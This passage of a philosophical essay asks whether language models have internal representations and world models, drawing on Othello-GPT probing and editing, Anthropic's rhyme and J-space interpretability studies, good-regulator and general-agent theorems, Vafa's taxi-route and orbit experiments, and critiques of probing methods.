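Yetman also uses a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples, each pairing a colour's name with its code (three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue). The examples all came from one part of the colour range and the test colours from another. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, but only 13% when the researchers paired names and codes at random. When they instead rotated the whole colour space, which changed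 every code but preserved the relations between colours, the figure was 36%. These altered pairs are unlikely to have been in the model's training data, so it must have used the relations between colours in some way. But 36% isn't very impressive, and the experiment didn't examine what happened inside the model.

### If not a table, then a representation?

After excluding a look-up table, Yetman considers representation the only serious option left. In part of his argument, he treats a system that works by look-up as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads an input. To do more than a finite automaton can, a system needs a memory that it can write to and read from, and he regards such a memory as a clear case of representation. He concludes that a language model is either a finite automaton without representations or something more powerful that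 has them.

This seems wrong, because a finite automaton needn't work by looking up whole inputs. For example, a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can start in "even" and switch whenever it reads a 1. After reading 1101 it has switched three times, so it is in "odd". The machine can generalise, because its final state shows whether any string contains an odd number of 1s, even a new string with a million digits. Its state also carries information about the string and determines its output, so the machine plausibly meets all four of Yetman's conditions and has representations.

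Yetman's own example of a driver called Maha suggests another gap, because it shows that a system can succeed in a new situation with neither a stored answer nor a representation. While Maha is on her way home, her partner asks her to fetch the children from school, and she has never driven there from where she is. If she succeeds, she may have used a map. But she may also have tried every route, or followed a rule such as "take every second right turn" that happens to lead to the school. Yetman says that such rules don't carry information about the world, so following them isn't using a representation in his sense. He uses the example to show that behaviour alone can't establish that a system has representations.

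Yetman's argument is stronger against the explanation that models interpolate, because interpolation depends on how the system measures similarity. If it only counted shared words, it would treat "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" as identical. To tell them apart, it needs states that vary with who did what, and if it uses those states to handle new sentences, they probably meet the four conditions for representation. Yetman replies similarly to the writer Ted Chiang, who compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A model may well compress its training text, but forming representations is one way of compressing it.

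Ruling out a lookup table gives researchers a reason to look for internal representations, but it doesn't show that a model has them. Better evidence comes from experiments that find an internal state and then change it.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times during a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which discs are black.

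In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Each of the 60 squares where players can move had its own token. The network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, so it had to learn even that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on about 80% of some 140,000 games from championship records, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

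The version trained on random Othello games gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time on games it hadn't seen. The rate was 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another version on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games from training, but the error rate on unseen games was only 0.02%. The network can't have memorised these move sequences, though it may have met some of the same board positions, because different sequences can lead to the same position.

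The researchers then trained probes to predict from a layer's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations, while their nonlinear probe had an extra layer of its own. The table shows the error rate at the best layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
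| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing that a square is empty would be wrong about 47% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the worry that a powerful probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board position on its own. The same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, which partly answers this worry but doesn't show that Othello-GPT uses the information about the board.

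To find out, Li and colleagues edited the activations. They kept the probe fixed and repeatedly adjusted the activations x in the direction that brought the probe's report closer to a board with one square changed:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the report is from the desired board, and α sets the size of each step. The researchers had to repeat the edit at several layers, because later layers received unedited information from earlier moves and partly restored the old board.

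The researchers compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves, and counted as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. Measured against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. When the researchers repeated this with 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence against the network using a table of games, which would have no entries for impossible positions. The result also passes Cao's test, because the predictions changed to fit the edited board rather than just getting worse.

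Because their linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in an essentially nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the same network stores it in a simpler form. Yetman reports that their linear probe could read the board when they labelled discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, instead of "black" and "white".

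This makes sense because the players normally alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. If mine and yours lie at opposite ends of a direction in the activations, black discs switch ends with every move, and no fixed weighted sum can pick them out on every turn. Labelling the discs from the mover's point of view also suits the task, since the same rule for legal moves then works for both players. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg turned a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a single vector at each layer, and the predicted moves changed accordingly.

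The states that carry the board seem to meet all four of Yetman's conditions. The probes show that these states carry information about the board, and the success of a simple probe suggests that later layers could exploit it. The edits show that the states have a causal role in choosing moves, and the network's choices are robust across millions of games. But the role condition may not hold equally throughout a game. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that late in a game the network often computes its next move before it computes the state of the board, which it can do because almost every empty square is a legal move by then.

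Evidence that language models internally represent the Othello board comes from more than one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

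### Many local rules

Some researchers doubt that Othello-GPT has a model of the game. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that the network relies on thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. One such rule might be "D3 is legal if D3 is empty, D4 is yours and D5 is mine". The network might have a separate rule for each line of squares, whereas a person would use one rule for the whole board.

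This criticism concerns how the network gets from the board to a move. It doesn't show that the network lacks a representation of the board, because a rule like the one for D3 needs states that indicate what is on D3, D4 and D5. Goldstein and Levinstein say the evidence suggests a patchwork of such rules alongside a model of the board. They think the patchwork may make the system less like a mind, because the system doesn't use a small set of rules to manipulate its representations.

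Narrow rules can also be reliable. A move in Othello is legal if and only if a straight line from the new square passes through one or more of the opponent's discs and then reaches one of the player's own. Counting every direction and length, there are 960 such patterns for the 60 squares where players can move. A network with a separate rule for each pattern would recognise every legal move on any arrangement of discs, including those that can't occur in a real game.

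There are about 24.6 million possible sequences for the first ten moves alone, and tracking the board reduces the problem to 960 patterns. So a network can use both a look-up table and a representation, since the entries in a small table can be about represented squares. But the narrow rules do weaken one argument for representations, because an explanation with hundreds of separate rules is less unified than "it picks a move the board allows", even if both mention the board.

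### Planning a rhyme

A plan concerns something that hasn't happened yet, unlike the board position a network uses to predict the next move. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Their method traces which internal features contribute to later features and to the output. In their main example, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model ends the second line with "rabbit".

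Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active when the model finished the first line, so it did not wait until the end of the second line to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a different second line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote one that ended in "green". Both edits also changed the words leading up to the last one.

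These features carry information about how the line will end, and the edits show that the model can exploit that information and does, which meets the conditions of information, exploitability and role. The behaviour condition is a little less certain, because Lindsey and colleagues examined couplets, and a system can plan couplets without planning anything longer. The edits also pass Cao's test, since the change in the line corresponds to the word the researchers put in.

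Yetman intends his conditions only for representations of how things are, and excludes those that specify what to bring about. A plan to end a line with "rabbit" is the second kind. It is like a cross a driver marks on her map to show where she wants to go. If she ends up elsewhere, that doesn't make the cross a mistaken report of where she went. The feature for "rabbit" can still pass Yetman's tests, because it helps cause the last word and a cause carries information about its effects. So his tests can show that the model uses a state about "rabbit", but not whether that state describes something or directs the model to bring it about.

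### Words that a model could say

The rhyme experiment concerned a word that the model was about to write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a July 2026 paper by researchers at Anthropic, reports on concepts that a model can put into words but often doesn't. Most of the work was on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The idea of a global workspace comes from neuroscience, where it means a limited store of information that many brain processes can use. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters this store.

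To find such concepts, they calculated how a small change in a layer's activations, h, would affect the last layer's activations at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the resulting matrices of derivatives, called Jacobians, over token positions and a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying a layer's activations by J and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words that these activations tend to make the model produce, now or later. Because J is an average over many contexts, the list reflects this general tendency rather than the effect of the activations in one context. Each word has its own direction in the activations, and Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

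In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", that word was prominent in the list. When the researchers replaced the "soccer" component of the activations with an equal amount of "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps like this brought the new word into the model's five most probable answers 88% of the time.

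This success isn't surprising, since the researchers chose the directions for their effect on words. In a more informative test, they measured the model's whole pattern of activation for a concept by asking it to talk about that concept, then split the pattern into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside typically accounted for only 6 or 7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it worked 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder worked 5% of the time, although the researchers scaled both changes to the same size. The remainder's success rate fell to zero when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

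The remainder differs from concept to concept, so it carries information about them, but the model can hardly exploit it to report what it is thinking of. The remainder might still be useful for other tasks. For reporting a concept, the part in the J-space meets the conditions of information, exploitability and role, and the range of categories is some evidence that the behaviour is robust.

Other experiments find states that meet fewer of the conditions. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. As it copied, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lists from successive layers. These states carry information about the calculation, but the copied sentence would have been the same without them. Unless the model later uses the result, they fail the role condition, as the map in the glove compartment does.

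Anthropic's summary of the research describes a better case for the role condition. Once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent, and changes to the J-space affect how well the model reasons. Yetman's argument from unification would lead us to expect a single state that serves several tasks like this, whereas a lookup table would need a separate entry for each question.

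The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open one. The comparison with consciousness is more controversial. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discuss it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary they wrote after several exchanges with one of the researchers. Yetman's conditions don't depend on this comparison, since a representation in his sense needn't be conscious.

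A model can also use a representation that it isn't ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked only for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lists. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared while the model was still reading the passage. They infer that the model represented the part of speech both times but made the label available only when the question required it. Anthropic also reports that models still use correct grammar when researchers suppress the J-space. So if some state carries the plural of "keys" forward to "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are", it probably lies outside the J-space, and researchers would need another method to find it.

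## Whether competent behaviour requires an internal model

The experiments on Othello-GPT and Claude revealed representations in those networks, but they don't show whether another system could do the same things without any. We therefore need an argument based on the task itself to establish the production reading of "requires".

### Representation-hungry tasks

Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, argued that the Watt governor and Brooks's robots were too easy a test, because the things they respond to can always be sensed. Tasks they called "representation-hungry" include those that concern absent, imaginary or merely possible things, such as planning for a bridge closure that may never happen. They also include tasks that depend on a feature whose instances have no common physical signature. For example, the valuable things in a room might be a ring, a stamp and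 a signed contract, and no sensor can detect their value directly.

A system may need an internal state to respond correctly to something absent. Suppose a robot sees a red or green light, and a minute after the light goes off it has to turn left if the light was red and right if it was green. If the surroundings are the same in both cases, something in the robot must differ, or it would turn the same way in both. Beer and Williams's agents needed a trace of the first object's size for this reason.

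The trace could be minimal, though. The robot might turn its wheels slightly to the left when it sees the red light and leave them there. By Bechtel's definition, the angle of the wheels then stands in for the colour, while an anti-representationalist can call it a lasting effect of the light. Some anti-representationalists therefore think such tasks can't settle the dispute, because we would first have to agree whether simpler cases like the governor involve representations. This seems right about past events but less convincing about a bridge closure that never happens, since that leaves no effects.

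Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld replied in 2018 that planning is a long activity in which people respond skilfully to what their surroundings offer, including tools and social practices. For instance, a planner might trace a detour on a road map. But the map is a representation, and she still has to connect the line she is drawing with a road closure she can't see.

The argument about features like value does not prove that a system needs a shared inner state. A system that collects valuables has to respond in the same way to the ring and the stamp, but each object could produce that response through a separate internal process. A shared state becomes useful when many responses depend on whether an object is valuable. With 50 kinds of valuable object and 10 responses, such as locking them away or insuring them, a system would need 500 links to connect each kind directly to each response,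 but only 60 to connect them through a shared state, which is a good reason to expect one.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove the statement in their title. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, and concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

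In their set-up, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. Regulation is optimal when the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), is as low as possible, which means that the outcome varies as little as it can. The table gives the temperature of an imaginary room for each combination of weather and response.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20° | 10° | 0° |
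| Mild | 30° | 20° | 10° |
| Hot | 40° | 30° | 20° |

Suppose the three kinds of weather are equally common. A regulator that never heats or cools leaves the room at each of three temperatures equally often, so H(Z) is 1.58 bits. A regulator that heats in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and cools in hot weather keeps the room at 20°, so H(Z) is zero.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's responses are a function h of the system's states. Here h takes cold to "heat", mild to "do nothing" and hot to "cool". Suppose instead that the regulator tosses a coin in mild weather to decide between doing nothing and cooling. The room is then at 20° five times in six and at 10° once in six, and the entropy H(Z) is 0.65 bits. Moving probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy, so each state leads to only one outcome under an optimal regulator.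 If two responses to a state have the same outcome, the regulator can drop one of them and do just as well, which leaves exactly one response to each state.

Conant and Ashby call h a model, but this only means that the same state always gets the same response. We could work out the weather from the responses in the table. But if the room were so well insulated that doing nothing always gave 20°, the simplest optimal regulator would do nothing in all weather. Its responses would still be a function of the weather, so it would count as a model of the weather, and so would a broken heater. The theorem also doesn't require a good outcome, since a heater that held the room at a constant 45° would give an entropy of zero.

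Even in this thin sense, the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators aren't models, and describe them as unnecessarily complex.

John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the title and summary of the 1970 paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He proposes that a regulator would have to construct a model if it could keep only a limited record of what it observes and learned only later which goal to serve. Suppose a hiker reads a weather forecast in the morning and finds out in the evening whether she has to choose clothes, a route or a starting time. Her notes must distinguish any two forecasts that call for different choices under some goal she might be given. If the possible goals are varied enough, the shortest adequate notes contain everything the forecast told her about the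 chances of different weather. This is a much better argument for models, because a constant response would no longer be good enough.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) repair the theorem differently. They count an agent as a good regulator if the agent and its environment, once in some set of acceptable combinations of their states, never leave that set. For example, a thermostat might switch on when the room falls to 19° and off when it reaches 20°, with the room warming by a degree per minute while the thermostat is on and cooling by a degree per minute while it is off. If the系统 starts in one of the combinations on-18°, on-19°, off-20° and off-21°, it stays among them. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 18° or 19°, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20° or 21°. When the thermostat's state changes,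 this belief changes as it would for a person who reasoned correctly from the sensor's signal, though perhaps with some forgetting.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator in this way, but the model may be trivial. A doorstop does its job without changing state, so the observer has to attribute the same belief to it at all times. A detective's states change with every clue, and in her case the interpretation describes something real about how she solves the case. Virgo and colleagues regard the attribution as a stance in Dennett's sense, which the observer can choose whether to adopt, although the patterns that make it possible belong to the system. Their theorem therefore guarantees that we can describe a regulator as having a model, but it doesn't guarantee that the regulator has states it uses as one.

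### Agents with many goals

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider, like Wentworth, an agent with a variety of goals. They conclude that no agent can generalise to long tasks without learning a model of the world. They present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, who thought that intelligent behaviour did not require such models.

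They assume a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can observe the current state completely and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities governing the world don't change. P<sub>ss′</sub>(a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with a bounded error.

A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is its depth, n. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't choose at random, but it makes no assumptions about the agent's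 training or design.

The proof gives a procedure for working out the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever opens a gate with probability p = 0.3. We ask the agent to press a blue or red button and then pull the lever ten times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the gate opens at most k times, and if it presses red, it succeeds if the gate opens more than k times. Its choice of button shows which outcome it is pursuing.

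The chance of at most two openings is about 38%, and the chance of at most three is about 65%. A perfect agent therefore presses red when k is 0, 1 or 2, and blue when k is 3 or more. It switches at 3, so we estimate p as 3/10. An agent with a δ of 0.5 could switch anywhere from 2 to 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

In general, the estimate P̂<sub>ss′</sub>(a) satisfies

|P̂<sub>ss′</sub>(a) − P<sub>ss′</sub>(a)| ≤ √[2P<sub>ss′</sub>(a)(1 − P<sub>ss′</sub>(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

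A goal with ten pulls has depth 21, because each pull takes two steps and the button takes one more. For p = 0.3 and δ = 0, the error is at most √(0.42/20), or about 0.14. With a hundred pulls, the depth is 201, and the error is at most about 0.05 even when δ is 0.2. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 201 gives the same error bound as a perfect agent at depth 21.

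Rare events are an exception. If p is 0.005, the error bound at depth 201 is about 0.007 even for a perfect agent, so an estimate of zero is still possible. Another exception is agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, however good it is. To open a gate right now, the agent only needs to pick the lever most likely to work, whatever that likelihood is.

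A simplified version of the recipe was tested on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. They were still close to the true ones on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

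*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and may act partly at random. This brings the theorem closer to real agents, which rarely see the whole state of their world. The new proof also requires less of the agent, because it needs goals that combine only two sequences of openings and failures, whereas the two alternatives for ten pulls in the original proof cover all 1,024 possible sequences.

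### Does the agent use the model?

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy, the rule that maps a history and a goal to an action, encodes a world model. They state that they do not prove the agent uses this model, for example to plan.

In the lever example, a researcher asks about each value of k, notes where the agent switches, and divides by ten to get 0.3. The agent might be a table that lists "red" for the first three questions and "blue" for the rest. The recipe would still recover 0.3, even though no entry in the table stands for that number and nothing in the machine uses it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a competent agent must contain a representation in Bechtel's or Yetman's sense.

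The newer theorem does show more than the older ones. A doorstop has a model by Virgo and colleagues' definition, but it couldn't pass a test with many goals. Neither could an agent that acts at random, although Richens and colleagues point out that we can invent beliefs and desires that fit its behaviour. An agent that passes must differ in some way from one suited to a lever that works 60% of the time. So the agent as a whole carries information about the lever, which meets Yetman's first condition.

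The size of a complete look-up table is again a reason to expect the agent to have something more than a table. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. With a hundred trials for each, the recipe requires putting more than 200,000 questions to the agent, and these cover a tiny part of what it must be able to do. One obvious way to produce all the answers is to store something like the 2,000 probabilities and compute the answers from them. A researcher could test for this as Meng and colleagues did with the Eiffel Tower, by changing one stored probability and checking the answers that depend on it.

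Richens and colleagues caution that experiments of this kind risk circular reasoning, because requiring an agent to adapt its behaviour sensibly after an edit amounts to assuming that it already has a causal model. The reasoning would be circular if researchers took the result for granted. But when Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's board, the network's predictions could have turned into nonsense and didn't.

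### Routes through Manhattan

The theorem implies that if we can't recover a good model from an agent, the agent must be bad at some goals. But it can still do very well on ordinary tests. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, and the networks never saw a map. Given new pairs of starting points and destinations, the networks nearly always produced turns that followed real streets to the destination. Probes could usually recover the taxi's current intersection from a network's activations.

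Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks' predictions were consistent with a single map. They used the Myhill–Nerode theorem from automata theory, according to which two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. If two routes to the same destination have reached the same intersection, a network with a correct map should allow the same further turns after each. If the routes have reached different intersections, the network should allow some continuation after one but not the other.

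Checking only the next turn is a poor test of whether a network has an internal model of a city's streets, because many intersections allow the same next turn. A network trained on random walks through a city scored 100% on treating equivalent routes alike when researchers considered only the next turn, but 50% when they considered the longer continuations needed to tell intersections apart.

The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with other legal ones. Replacing about 1% of the turns reduced the proportion of valid routes from nearly all to about two thirds for a network trained on shortest routes. The network trained on random walks was affected much less, presumably because its training included many odd turns.

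They applied the same tests to Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The network trained on random games recovered the true structure of the game and still produced nearly perfect games after some of its moves were forcibly changed. The network trained on championship games failed both tests.

These failures count against inferring a complete map from a network's success on ordinary routes, but not against Richens and colleagues' theorem, because a network that gets lost after a detour is not competent at a wide range of goals. The Othello results fit the theorem fairly well, since the network that could handle any legal position was also the one with the right model. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to either network, however, because they predict moves and don't pursue goals. The probe results also show that a network can keep track of its location without coherently representing where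 each turn would lead.

### Planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested for an internal model using what they call an inductive bias probe. They gave a trained network a few examples of a new task and looked at how it generalised from them. A network that already tracks the right quantities should generalise based on those quantities.

They trained a transformer to predict the movements of planets in simulated solar systems. By Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is

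F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that worked out orbits from masses and distances should need few examples to learn to report the force, and its answers should fall to a quarter when the distance doubles. The transformer predicted orbits very accurately, but its answers about force were poor. When the researchers used symbolic regression, a method that searches for the formula that best fits some data, they got a nonsensical law. As *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes, the failure persisted with a network the size of GPT-2 and 20 billion tokens of training data.

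The probe may show only which model the network lacks. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, and a network could predict a planet's position by fitting a curve to its earlier positions. Vafa and colleagues considered this possibility and looked for other regularities that their networks might have learned instead. They also found that networks that did better on such probes did better at new tasks that depend on the same underlying model. So whether a network has Newton's model or some other one matters in practice, even if both predict orbits.

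*From Kepler to Newton* asks why the force was missing, and traces the answer to what the network can look back at. For short time steps Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

x<sub>t+1</sub> ≈ 2x<sub>t</sub> − x<sub>t−1</sub> + a(Δt)²

where a is its acceleration. A network that sees only the last few positions has to supply the acceleration, and for that it needs something equivalent to the force. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and doesn't need the force at all. In the 2026 experiments, transformers with a long view of the past learned to fit ellipses, once the researchers had made some other changes to their training. Transformers that could attend only to the immediate past developed states that tracked the Newtonian force.

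Whether predicting orbits requires an internal model therefore depends on what we count as one. By Richens and colleagues' definition, anything that predicts the next state accurately enough has a world model, so an accurate orbit predictor has one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that people use "world model" for many kinds of system, and that a world model needs to capture only what matters for its purpose. But Vafa and colleagues' transformer is a counterexample to the claim that predicting orbits requires a state that stands for gravitational force.

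## Whether a representation can be found in any network

Vafa and colleagues looked for Newton's force in a network that predicts orbits and didn't find it. That result is informative only if their method wouldn't have found the force in every network. If researchers could find any representation in any network, citing one wouldn't explain how a particular network works.

### Can a rock run a program?

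Philosophers had this worry about computation before anyone had it about neural networks. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object goes through the states of every finite automaton. A few years later, John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

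The machine that switches between "even" and "odd" whenever it reads a 1 shows how Putnam's argument works. Given 1101, it goes through the states even, odd, even, even, odd. Suppose a rock in the sun warms from 10 to 14 degrees in the same time, one degree per step. We can define "even" as 10, 12 or 13 degrees and "odd" as 11 or 14. Under this mapping, the rock goes through the same sequence of states as the machine.

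We worked out the sequence ourselves and then wrote the mapping to fit it. If the input had been 1111, the machine would have ended in "even", but the rock would still have ended at 14 degrees, which we called "odd". The standard reply to Putnam is therefore that a mapping must support counterfactuals, meaning that it must also hold for inputs the system didn't receive. David Chalmers showed in 1996 that this isn't enough, because an object with a clock and a dial can meet the requirement for any automaton that takes no input. He also required separate parts of the automaton's state to correspond to separate parts of the object. Cummins had a similar aim when he said that interpretation must be direct, which means that the system, not the interpreter, has to do the computing.

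Researchers can test counterfactuals about a neural network much more easily than about a rock, because they can run the network on any input and change any activation. But the network's thousands of activations also allow far more contrived mappings than a rock's temperature does.

### What a successful probe shows

A probe is also a mapping, from activations to labels. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains what its success shows. If Z is the property and h the activations, then

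I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L

where L is the probe's average loss on new inputs, a measure of how far its predictions are from the right labels. Suppose singular and plural subjects are equally common, so that H(Z) is 1 bit, and the probe's loss is 0.2 bits. The activations then carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the subject's number. A probe's failure shows much less, because a better probe might have succeeded.

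However, activations carry much information that the network may never use. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the vectors a language model computes for the words of a sentence contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Processing the sentence can't add information about the property, and it loses none if different sentences always produce different vectors. The same argument applies to an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct.

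The same paper concludes that researchers should use the best probe available, because in terms of information there is no difference between finding structure in the vectors and learning the task. This seems right if we only want to measure information, but a very powerful probe may mislead us when we want to explain what the network does, because it may compute something that no part of the network computes.

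Even simple probes can memorise labels. If a layer has 4,096 activations, a linear probe can fit any labels, even random ones, on 4,097 sentences, unless the sentences' vectors line up in a special way. Researchers therefore test probes on new sentences, but these contain many of the same words.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe learns by itself. In a control task, each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always count as a verb. These labels played no part in the network's training, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which label goes with which word. Suppose one probe is 97% accurate on real parts of speech and 92% accurate on random labels, while another scores 96% and 70%. The second probe's result is better evidence that the network sorts words by part of speech, although the probe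 is slightly less accurate on real parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of ELMo, an early language model, did badly by this standard. Probes of its first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes of its second, but the gap between accuracy on real labels and accuracy on random labels was much larger for the second layer. So it wasn't clear which layer represented parts of speech better. Control tasks can't show whether the network uses what the probe finds.

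### Truth and negation

A probe may detect something real in a network but be labelled incorrectly. In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes meant to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The probes worked on statements like those in their training data. When the researchers added "not" to similar statements, the probes often did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse, so they hadn't simply learned to detect truth.

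In 2024, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that probes transferred better to new kinds of statement if the training data included statements together with their opposites. They also shifted a model's activations along the direction they had found, which made it treat false statements as true and vice versa.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues, also in 2024, explained the earlier failures. They proposed that two directions matter, and that the activations for a statement are roughly

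a = μ + τt<sub>G</sub> + τpt<sub>P</sub>

Here μ is an average, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t<sub>G</sub> separates true from false in the same way for both kinds of statement, while t<sub>P</sub> reverses the order for negated statements. If a probe is trained only on affirmative statements, p is always +1, so the training data can't separate the two directions and the probe learns something like their sum.

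Suppose the directions are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 1.2. The probe gives a true affirmative statement a score of 1 + 1.44, or 2.44. It gives a true negated statement a score of 1 − 1.44, or −0.44, so it classifies that statement as false. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can learn t<sub>G</sub> alone, which gives both statements a score of 1.

The second direction, t<sub>P</sub>, tracks whether a statement would be true with any "not" removed, because the product τp is +1 for both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France". The failed classifiers had probably found a mixture of this property and truth.

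Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in models from several developers, and their classifier distinguished true from false statements with 94% accuracy. Yuntai Bao and colleagues reported in 2025 that not every model has a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models tend to have clearer ones. A direction that passes the negation test might still track what people commonly say rather than what is true, or what the model accepts rather than what it believes.

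### What a swap adds

Researchers can go beyond a probe by taking activations from one run of a network and inserting them into another run. Given the text "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", a good language model continues with "Juana". It might first determine whether the giver was mentioned first or second, and then name the other person.

To test this, a researcher also runs the model on "Tom and Anna found a coin. Tom gave it to", which it continues with "Anna". The giver is the second person in the first text and the first person in the second. She then copies the state that she thinks carries the giver's position from the second run into the first. If the model still answers "Juana", the state made no difference. If it answers "Anna", the state carried the answer. But if it answers "Kristi", the state seems to have carried the giver's position, because the model now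 answers as though the first person in the first text were the giver. Neither run would have produced "Kristi" on its own. A random disturbance might occasionally produce the right name, but not consistently across hundreds of pairs of texts.

The swap shows that this state affects the answer in the way the two-step explanation predicts, whereas a probe could have shown only that the state carries information about the giver's position.

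Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, extends this test to whole algorithms. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm for the task and matches each of its variables to part of the network's activations. She then makes corresponding swaps in the algorithm and the network and counts how often their answers agree. If they always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

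A variable seldom matches a particular group of neurons, so researchers first convert the activations into new coordinates with a reversible function φ, called an alignment map. They swap some of the coordinates and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. In Geiger and colleagues' method, a program adjusts φ until the swaps have the predicted effects as often as possible. This helps researchers find a state that may be spread over many neurons, but it also brings back the problem of the rock, because φ is chosen to make the explanation work.

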